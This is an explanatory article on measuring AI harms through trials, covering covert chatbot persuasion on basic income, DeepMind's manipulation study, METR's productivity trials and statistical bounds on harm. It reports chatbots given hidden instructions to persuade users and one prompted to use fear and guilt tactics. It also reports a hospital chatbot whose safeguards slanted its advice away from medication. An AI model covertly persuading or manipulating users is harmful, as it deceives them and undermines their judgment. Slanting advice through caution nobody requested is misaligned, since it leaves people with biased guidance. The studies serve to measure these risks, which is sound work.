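Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a subtler version of this. They built a chatbot platform with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, of whom 4,423 enrolled. For four weeks, participants got used to the platform by doing paid tasks such as planning a trip. They could also import their preferences from an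 AI system they already used.

The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active participants to three groups for the next eight weeks.

- **Covert persuasion (1,422 people):** A hidden instruction told the chatbot to argue against the participant's existing view on universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. It could raise the topic at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally.
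- **Control (1,106 people):** The chatbot had no such instruction.
- **One overt conversation (632 people):** The chatbot had no such instruction during the eight weeks. In the final survey, participants had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view on basic income.

The third group repeated the usual survey experiment on people from the same population, using the same issue and questions, so the covert and overt results are much easier to compare than results from separate studies.

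Velez and colleagues tried to make covert persuasion easy. They chose basic income as the topic because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it is relevant to everyday conversations about jobs, money and automation. They also paid every participant $4 for each week with at least ten conversations. They expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the topic, but after five weeks only a third had.

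For all three groups, the researchers then added an economics story to the platform's daily news digest and suggested economic questions on its home page. By the end, the chatbot had mentioned basic income at least once to 60% of the covert group. Velez and colleagues estimate that reaching the same share without these changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations towards the position the chatbot promoted. The single overt conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. The share of people who supported a basic income of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point with covert persuasion and by 21 points with the overt conversation.

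### What missing exposure can and cannot explain

The 0.034 SD is an intention-to-treat effect, so it is averaged over the whole covert group, including the 40% who never saw the topic mentioned. If the instruction affected only the other 60%, the effect on them was 0.034 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.06 SD.

The chatbot sometimes hedged, so a mention was not always an argument for the assigned side. The calculation should also allow for people in the comparison groups who met the same argument by chance, though fewer than 1% did. Velez and colleagues therefore used a stricter measure, counting people as exposed only if the chatbot had argued the assigned side at least once. Among people who answered the final survey, assignment to the covert group raised the share exposed by 51 percentage points. By this measure, the effect among the exposed was 0.068 SD.

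This estimate assumes that nobody encountered the argument only because they were *not* in the covert group, which is safe because so few people in the other groups encountered it at all. It also assumes that the hidden instruction affected people's views only through conversations that argued the assigned side. This is less certain, and if the hedged mentions also persuaded people, 0.068 SD is too high.

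Missing exposure can't explain most of the gap. If the exposed participants had moved by 0.36 SD, as people did after the overt conversation, the average for the whole covert group would have been about 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 SD. The tenfold gap is the product of a roughly twofold difference in exposure and a roughly fivefold difference in effect on the people exposed. Velez and colleagues stress in their abstract that chatbots can't force users into overt persuasion, but the passing mentions in their study also had a weak effect.

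| Estimate | Effect (SD) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Covert persuasion, everyone assigned | 0.034 | −0.000 to 0.069 |
| Covert persuasion, among the exposed | 0.068 | 0.000 to 0.136 |
| Covert persuasion, everyone assigned who had an opening for the topic in the last 24 hours | 0.099 | 0.03 to 0.17 |
| Covert persuasion, the exposed among those with a recent opening | 0.14 | 0.04 to 0.24 |
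| One overt conversation | 0.36 | 0.305 to 0.412 |

The interval for the main covert effect just touches zero. Velez and colleagues call the result statistically significant because they had planned a one-sided test, which counts only movement towards the chatbot's side as evidence. That test gave a p-value of 0.025, whereas an ordinary two-sided test would give about 0.05. The trial is therefore weak evidence that covert persuasion worked at all. It is strong evidence that covert persuasion did much less than the overt conversation, because even the top of the interval is only about a fifth of the overt effect of 0.36.

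On the yes-or-no question, the estimated shift was 1 percentage point, but the interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. That is less reassuring for elections, because a shift of 3.7 points would decide many close votes.

One likely reason the effect was weak among exposed participants is that their conversations contained little about basic income. In covert conversations that raised the topic, the sentences naming it totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt conversations, where participants had nothing else to discuss. The earlier experiments suggest that chatbots persuade by supplying many claims, which don't fit in one or two sentences.

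Velez and colleagues also report that people likely to have more covert conversations about basic income were no more persuaded than others. The trial could hardly have detected a dose effect, so this result is weak evidence against one. The researchers divided participants into thirds by how many openings for the topic they had created before the experiment. In the lowest third, 39% met the argument at least once, compared with 63% in the highest. At 0.068 SD per exposed person, the expected difference between those thirds is only about 0.016 SD, which is smaller than the standard error for the whole trial (0.018 SD), and a comparison of thirds is less precise.

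Timing also favoured the overt conversation, because its effect was measured within minutes, while people in the covert group might have seen their last argument weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before the survey, the effect on those exposed was 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the overt effect. Velez and colleagues caution that this comparison isn't randomised, because openings depended on what people chose to discuss.

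The researchers had planned to survey everyone again after four weeks but cancelled this because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 SD effect would have lasted. If it had faded as much as GPT-4o's effect did in the 2025 UK experiments, about 0.14 SD would have remained after a month. That is about twice the covert effect among people who were exposed, while the original 0.36 SD is about five times that effect.

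Both of the platform's models could persuade people. In a separate experiment on Prolific, one overt conversation about basic income moved people by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2, the default model, and by 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5.

Secrecy does not seem to have been the main obstacle either. During the first month, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue that social media benefits mental health, while the rest got a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD, and 0.10 SD remained three weeks later. The researchers did not preregister this pilot (publish their plan for it in advance), but it suggests that a covert instruction can work when people are already discussing the topic and the chatbot is free to argue at length.

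### A hospital chatbot that most patients ignored

In the hospital experiment in *Directional AI Advice*, exposure was even lower, but the effect on those exposed was large. For a month in 2025, the hospital in Sichuan sent a chatbot link to a random half of the adult patients who booked online with certain doctors. Patients used it before 998 of 5,828 visits, or 17.1%.

Offering the chatbot reduced the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from a baseline of about 87%, and increased the share that included a diagnostic test by 2.7 points. The comparison group had no access to the chatbot, and 17.1% of those offered it used it, so using it lowered the prescription share by about 27 points (4.6 ÷ 0.171) and raised the testing share by about 16 points (2.7 ÷ 0.171).

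The 4.6-point figure estimates the effect of offering the same link to similar patients. The 27-point figure estimates the effect of using the chatbot, but only for the kind of patient who took up the offer. Younger patients, men, people with jobs and first-time visitors were more likely to do so. If a hospital persuaded everyone to use the chatbot, the effect on the new users could be larger or smaller than 27 points.

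A 27-point fall is surprisingly large, given that most patients sent the chatbot only one message. The estimate also depends on the offer having had no effect on patients who ignored it. The hospital sent a separate message encouraging patients to use the chatbot. If that message alone led some of them to prepare questions for the doctor, dividing the whole effect by 17.1% would overstate the chatbot's effect.

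Still, a short conversation might matter more here than in the basic-income trial, because the patients had a medical problem and were about to make a decision with a doctor. They also didn't need to raise the subject of drugs themselves. Patients mentioned general medication in 11.4% of their messages, but the chatbot discussed it in 58.9% of its replies. In the basic-income trial, the chatbot worked its topic into only about 3.4% of conversations. The patients' chatbot usually added warnings when it discussed medication, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time they came up.

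The hospital chatbot's advice leaned towards taking fewer drugs, though nobody had told it to persuade patients to do so. The researchers attribute this slant to safeguards that developers add partly to avoid legal liability. Such a slant can reach almost everyone who asks a relevant question, so users may often get biased advice on other subjects even if covert political persuasion is rare. Money and health raise further questions about manipulation because the stakes and the users' goals differ.

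### When people ask for advice

The basic-income trial tested whether a chatbot could bring politics into conversations about something else, but some voters raise politics themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles who asked Claude how to vote strategically in the mayoral primary. Claude linked to voter guides, described each race and advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass. Because this voter sought advice and was ready to act on it, her situation was closer to the trial's overt conversation than to its covert mentions.

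Such requests are a very small share of chatbot use. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and only about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* likewise found that people get information from Claude rather than recommendations, and look for more of it near elections.

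A small share of conversations can still involve many people, so measuring exposure requires counting people as well as conversations. In the covert group, only 3.4% of conversations mentioned basic income, but 60% of participants had at least one that did, because each person had about 65 conversations in eight weeks. If elections came up at random in 0.51% of conversations, about 28% of people who had 65 conversations would discuss an election at least once. The real share is probably lower, because people interested in politics will account for many of the election conversations and most users, unlike the participants, are not paid to chat ten times a week.

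Because of the trial's other limits, covert persuasion could have a smaller or larger effect in everyday use than it did here. Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to change, so they expect a smaller effect on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. The payments and the added news story also created more opportunities for persuasion than ordinary use would. But participants had agreed to join a study that might show them persuasive information, which may have put them on guard. The hidden instruction was also deliberately restrained. A company could train a model specifically to persuade, give it biased sources, or tilt its answers on many political subjects at once.

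More forceful persuasion might drive users away. Even with the restrained instruction, people in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it (differences of 0.11 to 0.13 SD). They did not send noticeably fewer messages, but the researchers were paying them to keep chatting, so this is weak evidence of whether they would have stayed by choice.

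Eight weeks is also short compared with a relationship that lasts years. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as people come to trust them and form one-sided emotional attachments to them. In the basic-income trial, the estimated covert effect was 0.060 SD among people who already trusted the platform and 0.021 SD among those who did not, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.38). A platform people have used for a month is also a poor proxy for a companion chatbot they confide in every night.

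People who choose an openly partisan chatbot would see its arguments often, but they would probably already agree with most of them. In the basic-income trial, the chatbot argued against people's existing views (except for the few who had none), so the trial cannot show whether a chatbot that keeps agreeing with its users makes their views more extreme. Measuring that would require a trial in which the chatbot takes the user's side and enough of the participants are people who would choose such a chatbot themselves.

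## Why an effect size changes with the setting

One overt conversation about basic income moved people by 0.36 SD in Velez and colleagues' eight-week trial, but by 0.56 SD in their separate experiment on Prolific with the platform's default model. Differences in exposure can't explain the gap, because people in both studies had the conversation. An effect size depends on the model, the comparison condition, the dose, the outcome measure, the people and the date.

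### Comparison, dose and scale

An effect size depends partly on what the comparison group does. In the invented trial, the chatbot group ended with a mean loneliness score of 43, and the comparison group, which got no chatbot, ended with 41. Suppose the researchers had asked the comparison group to phone a friend every day, and its mean had ended at 38. The same chatbot would have appeared to raise loneliness by 5 points instead of 2. If they had asked the comparison group to scroll through social media, and its mean had ended at 44, the chatbot would have appeared to reduce loneliness by 1 point. All three results could be correct, but the most useful for a regulator is the one from the trial whose comparison group did what users would do without the chatbot.

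A baseline without AI is hard to establish when AI is already part of so many other tools. The practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed had seen some comparison groups limited to basic internet search and others given access to human experts or alternative software. One expert pointed out that programmers had autocomplete long before they had AI coding assistants, so a trial of an assistant measures its advantage over the software the comparison group already had.

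The 2 points also reflect one conversation a day for four weeks. Multiplying by five would not reliably give the effect of five conversations a day, because the harm may level off or may begin only above some threshold.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the choice of scale also matters. An odds ratio of 2 raises the rate of a harm from 50% to 67%, or 17 more people in every hundred, but from 1% to only about 2%, or one more person in every hundred.

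A standardised effect can change just because researchers recruit differently. Suppose two teams test the same chatbot, and it raises loneliness by 2 points in both trials. One team accepts anyone who applies, while the other accepts only applicants with middling loneliness scores. Scores will vary less in the second trial, so the same 2-point rise will be a larger standardised effect there.

| | Open recruitment | Middling scores only |
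|---|---|---|
| Rise in loneliness | 2 points | 2 points |
| Standard deviation of scores | 10 points | 4 points |
| Standardised effect | 0.2 SD | 0.5 SD |

A reader who saw only the last row would think the chatbot did two and a half times as much damage in the second trial. Random measurement error instead makes the standardised effect smaller. If people's true loneliness has an SD of 8 points and a hurried questionnaire adds random error with an SD of 6, the recorded scores have an SD of √(8² + 6²) = 10. A 2-point rise is then 0.2 SD, compared with 0.25 SD on an error-free questionnaire. Researchers can prevent this confusion by reporting the raw change and the SD alongside the standardised effect.

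### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

Several of these problems appear in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study. It tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model in nine experiments with 10,101 crowd workers in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a national policy, divided a hypothetical sum between a steady fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented health supplements.

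Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read information cards, while the rest had at least five exchanges with a chatbot that had a hidden goal of promoting one side. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. They gave the other version the goal but told it not to deceive or invent misinformation. Participants then gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it, with part of their bonus payment apparently at stake.

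The cards also favoured one side, so the study's odds ratios compare a slanted chatbot with slanted reading material. The study had no group that received neutral information or no information.

One outcome was whether people who were neutral or already leaned towards the promoted side came to hold that view much more strongly. The table compares the cards with the chatbot instructed to manipulate.

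| Domain | Belief strengthened, cards | Belief strengthened, chatbot | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 17% | 49% | 4.76 (3.65 to 6.21) |
| Public policy | 47% | 56% | 1.46 (1.17 to 1.81) |
| Health | 58% | 59% | 1.04 (0.82 to 1.32) |

By odds ratio, the chatbot was by far the most persuasive on finance and no better than the cards on health. Yet the share of chatbot users whose belief grew stronger was lowest in finance and highest in health. The two measures rank the topics differently because the cards worked less well on finance than on health. If the finance chatbot had been compared with cards that worked as well as the health cards, its odds ratio would have been about 0.7, and it would have looked less persuasive than the cards.

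King (2026) reports in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, that the AI was least effective at manipulating people on health topics. This matches the odds ratios, but it doesn't show that people are hard to influence about their health. Akbulut and colleagues note that the health cards used for comparison were unusually effective, perhaps because they presented focus group reviews, whereas the finance cards gave analysts' views and the policy cards summarised search results.

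The chatbot may also have been weaker on health. Participants rated it as less knowledgeable, less helpful and more repetitive on that topic, and the researchers suspect that its safeguards on health made it follow its script too rigidly. Without instructions to manipulate, it strengthened beliefs in only 50% of people, significantly fewer than the cards did. A group that received no information would have helped show whether the cards were persuasive or whether people's opinions shift easily whatever they read.

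The size of the effect also depended on the outcome. In finance, the manipulative chatbot increased the share of people with a strengthened belief by 32 percentage points compared with the cards. The share who invested some of their bonus in the strategy they had just chosen rose by only 10 points, from 52% to 62%. Requests to talk to a financial adviser rose by less than 3 points, which could be chance. In the other domains, the chatbot had no clear effect on what people did with their money. The odds ratio was 1.25 for donating to a campaign group (0.99 to 1.58) and 1.16 for giving up some of the bonus to try a supplement (0.87 to 1.53).

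Even the belief measure depends on where people start. To count as strengthened, a belief had to move at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Someone who began at 50 had to move 25 points, but someone who began at 90 had to move only 5. Two groups that shifted by the same number of points could therefore have very different shares of strengthened beliefs.

### Differences between countries and between instructions

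All 12 outcomes, four in each domain, differed by country. Results in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in 5 of 12. In the policy and health experiments, Indian participants were more likely to commit money or agree to a further step, such as signing a petition, but their beliefs were less likely to grow stronger. A study that measured only beliefs would therefore have ranked the countries differently from one that measured only behaviour.

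These tests pooled the chatbot groups with the card group, so they show that people in the three countries responded differently to the experiment as a whole, but not that the chatbot's advantage over the cards differed between countries. If Indian participants gave more money both after reading cards and after talking to the chatbot, we would learn little about AI from the country difference. Indian participants also considered different policies and funds, and their risky fund could lose "30% or more" in a bad year, compared with 25% or more in the UK and US version. Akbulut and colleagues sensibly conclude that results from one country may not hold in another, but their tests don't identify what would have to be adjusted.

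Telling the chatbot to manipulate people changed its behaviour much more than it changed the outcomes. In the policy experiments, a second language model found manipulative cues in 30.3% of the chatbot's replies when it had been told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it had not. The chatbot strengthened beliefs in 56% of people with the instruction and 55% without it, and none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly. Across all three domains, 3 of 12 outcomes differed significantly.

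The cue rates rose to 64.5% and 22.3% when simulated participants, rather than real people, talked to the chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues attribute the increase to differences in how real and simulated people converse, but the researchers were also free to prompt the chatbot more aggressively when no real person would read its replies.

The study's largest limitation is that nobody in it came to real harm. The funds, supplements and campaign groups were fictitious, the amounts were small, and the researchers explained everything afterwards, which they considered ethically necessary. The study also counts ordinary persuasion as success, though in many conceivable scenarios, such as a chatbot talking someone into the steadier fund, it would have hurt nobody. The researchers did not test groups, voice or video, techniques that target vulnerable people, or topics such as companionship and mental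 health. King adds that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

### Reweighting an effect for a different population

Researchers can sometimes calculate what an effect would be in another population instead of guessing. The usual method is to estimate the effect separately for each kind of person in the trial, then average those effects using the proportions in the population of interest:

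effect in new population = Σ (share of new population in group *x* × effect in group *x*).

The groups need to be defined by effect modifiers, features that change the size or direction of the effect. If the invented companion chatbot is much worse for people who live alone, for example, then living alone is an effect modifier.

| | Effect on loneliness | Share of trial participants | Share of the product's users |
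|---|---|---|---|
| Live alone | +6 points | 20% | 60% |
| Live with others | +1 point | 80% | 40% |

The trial average is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 points. Among the product's users, the average is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 4 points. The average harm doubles even though the chatbot affects each kind of person as it did in the trial.

The new estimate is less precise because it relies heavily on the 80 of 400 participants who lived alone. If those 80 were split evenly between the two conditions, and scores in each group had an SD of 10, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.2 to 6.8 points, compared with 0.04 to 3.96 for the original average. If nobody in the trial had lived alone, the calculation would be impossible.

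Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, and his colleague Elias Bareinboim worked out when this kind of calculation is valid. Their method begins with a diagram of what causes what. Researchers then mark every variable that may work differently, or be distributed differently, in the new population. In their notation, the reweighting formula is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z),

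where the sum runs over all values of z. The left side is the probability of outcome y in the new population if everyone there received treatment x. The first term on the right comes from the trial, and the second is the distribution of the modifiers z in the new population. The formula holds if, for people with the same z who receive the same treatment, knowing which population they belong to says nothing more about their outcome.

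This condition rules out some adjustments that seem reasonable. Suppose the chatbot had a larger effect on cat owners in the trial, but only because cat owners in that city were more likely to live alone. In the new population, cat ownership is more common because many families have cats, but living alone is not. Reweighting by cat ownership would predict a larger average harm, even though the harm would be the same as in the trial. Researchers can't detect this mistake from the trial data alone, because the two features are hard to tell apart there. They also need to know why cat owners were affected more.

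Researchers also can't use the simple reweighting formula with a variable that the chatbot changes, such as how often people see their friends after they start using it. The distribution of that variable in the new population depends on chatbot use, so it needs a different formula. If the study population and the new one differ in an unmeasured factor that directly affects the outcome, reweighting the measured groups will not correct for the difference, and researchers will probably need to collect data from the new population.

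India and the UK, which the DeepMind study compared, differ in many ways, including income, language and familiarity with chatbots. Even a perfect estimate of the chatbot's effect in each country would not predict its effect in Brazil unless the researchers also knew which of those differences mattered and how Brazilians compare on them.

### Cartwright's supporting factors

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright uses the term "support factors" for the other conditions a cause needs in order to work. For example, striking a match lights it only if the match is dry and there is oxygen. Cartwright argues that a trial shows that something worked somewhere, with the support factors present there.

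In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie discuss a nutrition programme that taught mothers in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu how to feed their children better. The programme appeared to succeed, but a similar one in Bangladesh had little effect. In many Bangladeshi households, men did the shopping and a mother-in-law controlled how food was shared out, so the women who received the advice could not act on it.

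A support factor is also an effect modifier, but subgroup analysis can't detect it if every participant in the trial has it, because there is nobody without it to compare them with. Everyone in DeepMind's finance experiment had bonus money in an online wallet and could invest it immediately. A user whose savings are in a fixed-term account might be just as convinced by the chatbot but not act on it. A user with a trading app and a large credit limit might lose far more than any participant could.

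Cartwright's approach relies on local knowledge, which is harder to standardise than a formula and easier to get wrong. Pearl and Bareinboim's method also needs this knowledge, because somebody has to draw the diagram and mark where the settings differ. The two approaches work best together. Researchers can use interviews or observation to choose which factors to measure, and the formula to estimate how much those factors matter.

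### The range to expect in the next study

When several trials of similar systems exist, researchers can use a random-effects meta-analysis to measure how much the effect varies between settings, even if they can't explain why. This method treats each trial as having its own true effect. It produces a confidence interval for the mean of those effects and a **prediction interval**, the range in which the true effect in one new setting will probably lie.

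Suppose ten trials of companion chatbots find an average rise in loneliness of 0.20 SD, with a standard error of 0.05. The true effects vary between settings with a standard deviation of 0.15, usually written τ. The 95% confidence interval for the average is 0.20 ± 1.96 × 0.05, or 0.10 to 0.30 SD. A common formula for the prediction interval is

mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²),

where SE is the standard error of the mean and t is about 2.31 for ten trials. This gives 0.20 ± 0.36, or −0.16 to 0.56 SD.

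Both intervals are correct. The chatbots increase loneliness on average, but in the next setting they could plausibly reduce it, or increase it by nearly three times the average. More trials would narrow the confidence interval almost to a point. The prediction interval would never become narrower than about −0.09 to 0.49, because the true effect differs between settings. The range of −0.2 to 0.5 calculated earlier from Mitchell's laboratory and field comparisons serves a similar purpose.

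A prediction interval assumes that the new setting resembles the earlier ones as much as those resemble each other. Ten trials on paid adults would not give a trustworthy interval for teenagers using a chatbot at night, or for a model released two years later.

### When the model and its users change

No trial can avoid differences in setting that come with the passage of time. In the study by Paskov and colleagues, an expert preparing a cybersecurity experiment noticed that a public model that had been able to run code was starting to refuse more requests. The version the team had planned the experiment around was no longer available. A trial can still estimate the average effect of access to a changing system over a given period if each update reaches everyone in the AI group at once. But if participants have different versions at the same time, they are not all receiving the same treatment,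 and it is hard to tell what caused the result.

Users also change with practice. An expert from an AI company expected complete novices to benefit little from a model, but thought the same people might succeed at the same task after six months of practice. Another expert said that researchers running safety studies often confuse how well people can use a model today with how well they will use it a few years after its release. A trial measures only the first. Developers could help by keeping fixed versions of their models available to researchers for the length of a study, but the users would still change during that time.

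METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, encountered these problems when it tried to repeat one of its own trials. Between February and June 2025, it had measured how AI tools affected the speed of experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

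That interval describes how precisely METR measured the effect in this one setting. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* uses data on past studies in medicine and economics to model how much the effect might vary between studies. Effects varied more in the economics data than in the medical data, and the analysis suggests that AI's effects may vary as widely as those in economics.

In August 2025, METR began a second trial using newer tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers were now 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new developers were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals include no effect, and METR considers the results very weak evidence of how much AI speeds up developers.

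The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. METR reports in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) that more developers were declining to take part for this reason. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also made recruitment harder. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One wrote, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours". The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most, so METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates.

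Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long a task took. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. A trial that took companion chatbots away from their most devoted users would probably meet similar resistance, and would lose the people who might be most affected.

Reweighting would not solve METR's problem, because there is no data on tasks that nobody submits. Another difficulty is that people choose different tasks once they have AI. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four writing code changes. Each document or code change takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change, and the engineer still spends four hours on each activity, producing four documents and eight code changes.

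An engineer whose old workload took eight hours and would now take six with AI has become 33% more productive. Measured on the new workload, which takes eight hours and would have taken twelve without AI, the same engineer has become 50% more productive. Under simplifying assumptions, the increase in the value of the work lies between these two figures. If AI makes code changes five times faster, and each originally took five hours, the same two measures can give 67% and 200%. Both measures are valid, so a trial needs to specify which workload it used.

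The size of the effect also depends on which outcome is measured. In a METR survey published in May 2026, 349 technical workers typically estimated that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, though METR doubts that the increase was that large. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive but did not increase the firms' software output by as much. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review, which took longer and led to more revisions.

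METR has since piloted a design that avoids some of these difficulties by giving everyone the same task. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for training a language model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

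In the later trial, participants could not hold back unsuitable tasks, and nobody had to work without AI. But the comparison was with an older AI model instead of no AI, and participants worked on a single assignment instead of their own work. The 1.8 therefore can't be compared directly with the 19% slowdown of 2025, so the two figures don't show how much more useful AI became between the trials.

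## What an average effect can hide

Even if a trial recruits the right people and tests the current model, its average effect won't show how many participants the system harmed. In the invented companion-chatbot trial, for example, mean loneliness could have risen by 2 points because the chatbot made many people lonelier and nearly as many less lonely.

### How many people were harmed?

Nobody can count the people a system harmed, because each participant either used it or did not, so nobody can see how the same person would have done otherwise. Someone who did badly after using it might have done badly anyway. For a yes-or-no outcome, there are four kinds of people: those who would do well with or without the system, those who would do badly either way, those it helps, and those it harms.

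| | Outcome without the system | Outcome with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed | Good | Bad |
| Helped | Bad | Good |
| Bad either way | Bad | Bad |
| Good either way | Good | Good |

Suppose 10% of people have a bad outcome in both groups of a large trial, so the average effect is zero.

1. The bad outcomes in the AI group belong to people the system harmed and people who would have done badly either way. Together they make up 10%.
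2. The bad outcomes in the comparison group belong to people the system would have helped and people who would have done badly either way. Together they also make up 10%.
3. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, so the share who do badly either way is the same in both. The share harmed must therefore equal the share helped.
4. The share who do badly either way could be anything from 0 to 10%. So the system may have harmed anywhere from 0 to 10% of people, and helped just as many.

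If bad outcomes are equally common in the AI group and the comparison group, it could be that the system made no difference to anyone, or that it caused every bad outcome in the AI group and would have prevented every one in the comparison group. Researchers could not distinguish these extremes even in a trial with a million participants, because both produce the same data.

If p₁ is the share of bad outcomes with the system and p₀ the share without it, the general rule is

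max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀).

The system must have harmed at least enough people to account for any excess of bad outcomes in the AI group, which gives the lower bound. It cannot have harmed more people than did badly with it, or more than would have done well without it, which gives the upper bound. In the invented trial, 12% of the chatbot group and 8% of the comparison group were severely lonely, so the chatbot made between 4% and 12% of people severely lonely and prevented severe loneliness in between 0% and 8%. These bounds assume that both percentages are exact, but they are estimates from a trial with only 40 severe cases.

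Kallus (2022) proves in *What's the Harm?* that these bounds are the tightest possible from the outcomes alone. Information about the participants can narrow the bounds. Suppose again that 10% of people do badly in both groups, but that a fifth of participants live alone and the system affects those participants differently.

| | Bad outcomes with the system | Bad outcomes without it |
|---|---|---|
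| Live alone (20% of participants) | 30% | 10% |
| Live with others (80%) | 5% | 10% |
| Everyone | 10% | 10% |

The system must have harmed at least 20% of those who live alone, which is 4% of all participants. The lower bound therefore rises from 0 to 4%, even though the average effect is still zero. The upper bound stays at 10%, and for a rare harm it can fall only if researchers find a group in which the bad outcome is common, because only there can 1 − p₀ be smaller than p₁. Researchers can therefore find hidden harm by learning more about participants, but they can seldom rule it out this way.

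Economists faced this problem when they evaluated social programmes. *Making The Most Out Of Programme Evaluations and Social Experiments* (Heckman, Smith and Clements, 1997) found that people's responses to programmes differed enough to matter, but that bounds of this kind were not very informative. *Sharp Bounds on the Distribution of Treatment Effects and Their Statistical Inference* (Fan and Park, 2010) showed how to estimate the tightest bounds from a sample and calculate confidence intervals for them.

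Researchers can get a more exact answer by adding an assumption. In *Making the Most Out Of Social Experiments*, Clements, Heckman and Smith analysed women's earnings and employment in a social experiment. To get a plausible spread of effects, they had to assume that women who would do well without the programme would mostly do well with it too. In the 10% example, the strictest version of that assumption implies that the system harmed nobody, so a safety researcher can't use it to find out whether anyone was harmed.

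### Small shifts in the average, large changes at the extreme

Severe harm may affect only people at the far end of a scale. Suppose loneliness scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and serious harm begins 3 standard deviations (SD) above the mean. About 1,350 people in a million score above that point. If a chatbot raises everyone's score by 0.1 SD, the threshold is only 2.9 SD above the new mean, and about 1,870 people in a million score above it. Serious harm becomes 38% more common, even though many researchers would call the shift negligible.

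If the mean instead stays the same but the spread grows by 10%, the threshold is 3 ÷ 1.1 = 2.73 of the new SDs above the mean. About 3,190 people are then beyond it, so serious harm has more than doubled even though the average effect is zero.

A chatbot could leave average loneliness unchanged yet seriously harm more people if it comforted those who were not very lonely and isolated those who were. In the comparison group of the invented trial, scores have a mean of 41 and a standard deviation of 10, so serious harm would begin at 71, three standard deviations above the mean. If every score moved 10% further from the mean, someone at 31 would drop to 30, while someone at 69 would rise to nearly 72 and cross the threshold.

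The further out the harm begins, the more a change in spread matters.

| Harm begins at | People affected per million, no chatbot | Mean 0.1 SD higher | Spread 10% wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 SD | 22,750 | 28,720 | 34,520 |
| 3 SD | 1,350 | 1,870 | 3,190 |
| 4 SD | 32 | 48 | 138 |

These figures are only illustrations. Real questionnaires have a maximum score and often give lopsided distributions, and a small departure from the normal curve can greatly change the numbers at the extreme. The wider spread also depends on the assumption that the loneliest people fare worst. If the chatbot's effect were unrelated to how lonely people were at the start, individual effects would need an SD of about 0.46 to widen the spread by 10%, which is a lot of variation for a product with no average effect.

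### Too few people to see it

A trial with 200 people in each group would usually include nobody beyond 3 standard deviations, with or without the chatbot. Researchers may then correctly report that no serious harm occurred in the trial, but this is weak evidence about whether the product causes serious harm in real use.

If none of the *n* participants in a study suffers serious harm, a true rate of up to about 3/*n* is still reasonably compatible with that result. This is the **rule of three**, and 3/*n* is approximately the upper 95% confidence limit. If each participant independently has a probability *p* of serious harm, the probability that none of them suffers it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when *p* is small. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives np ≈ 3.0.

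If no events occur among 1,000 participants who used the system, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would be 300,000 people for a product with 100 million similar users. With the 200 people in the invented chatbot group, the upper limit is 1.5%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 participants with no events. These limits apply only to the period the trial covered and to people like those in it.

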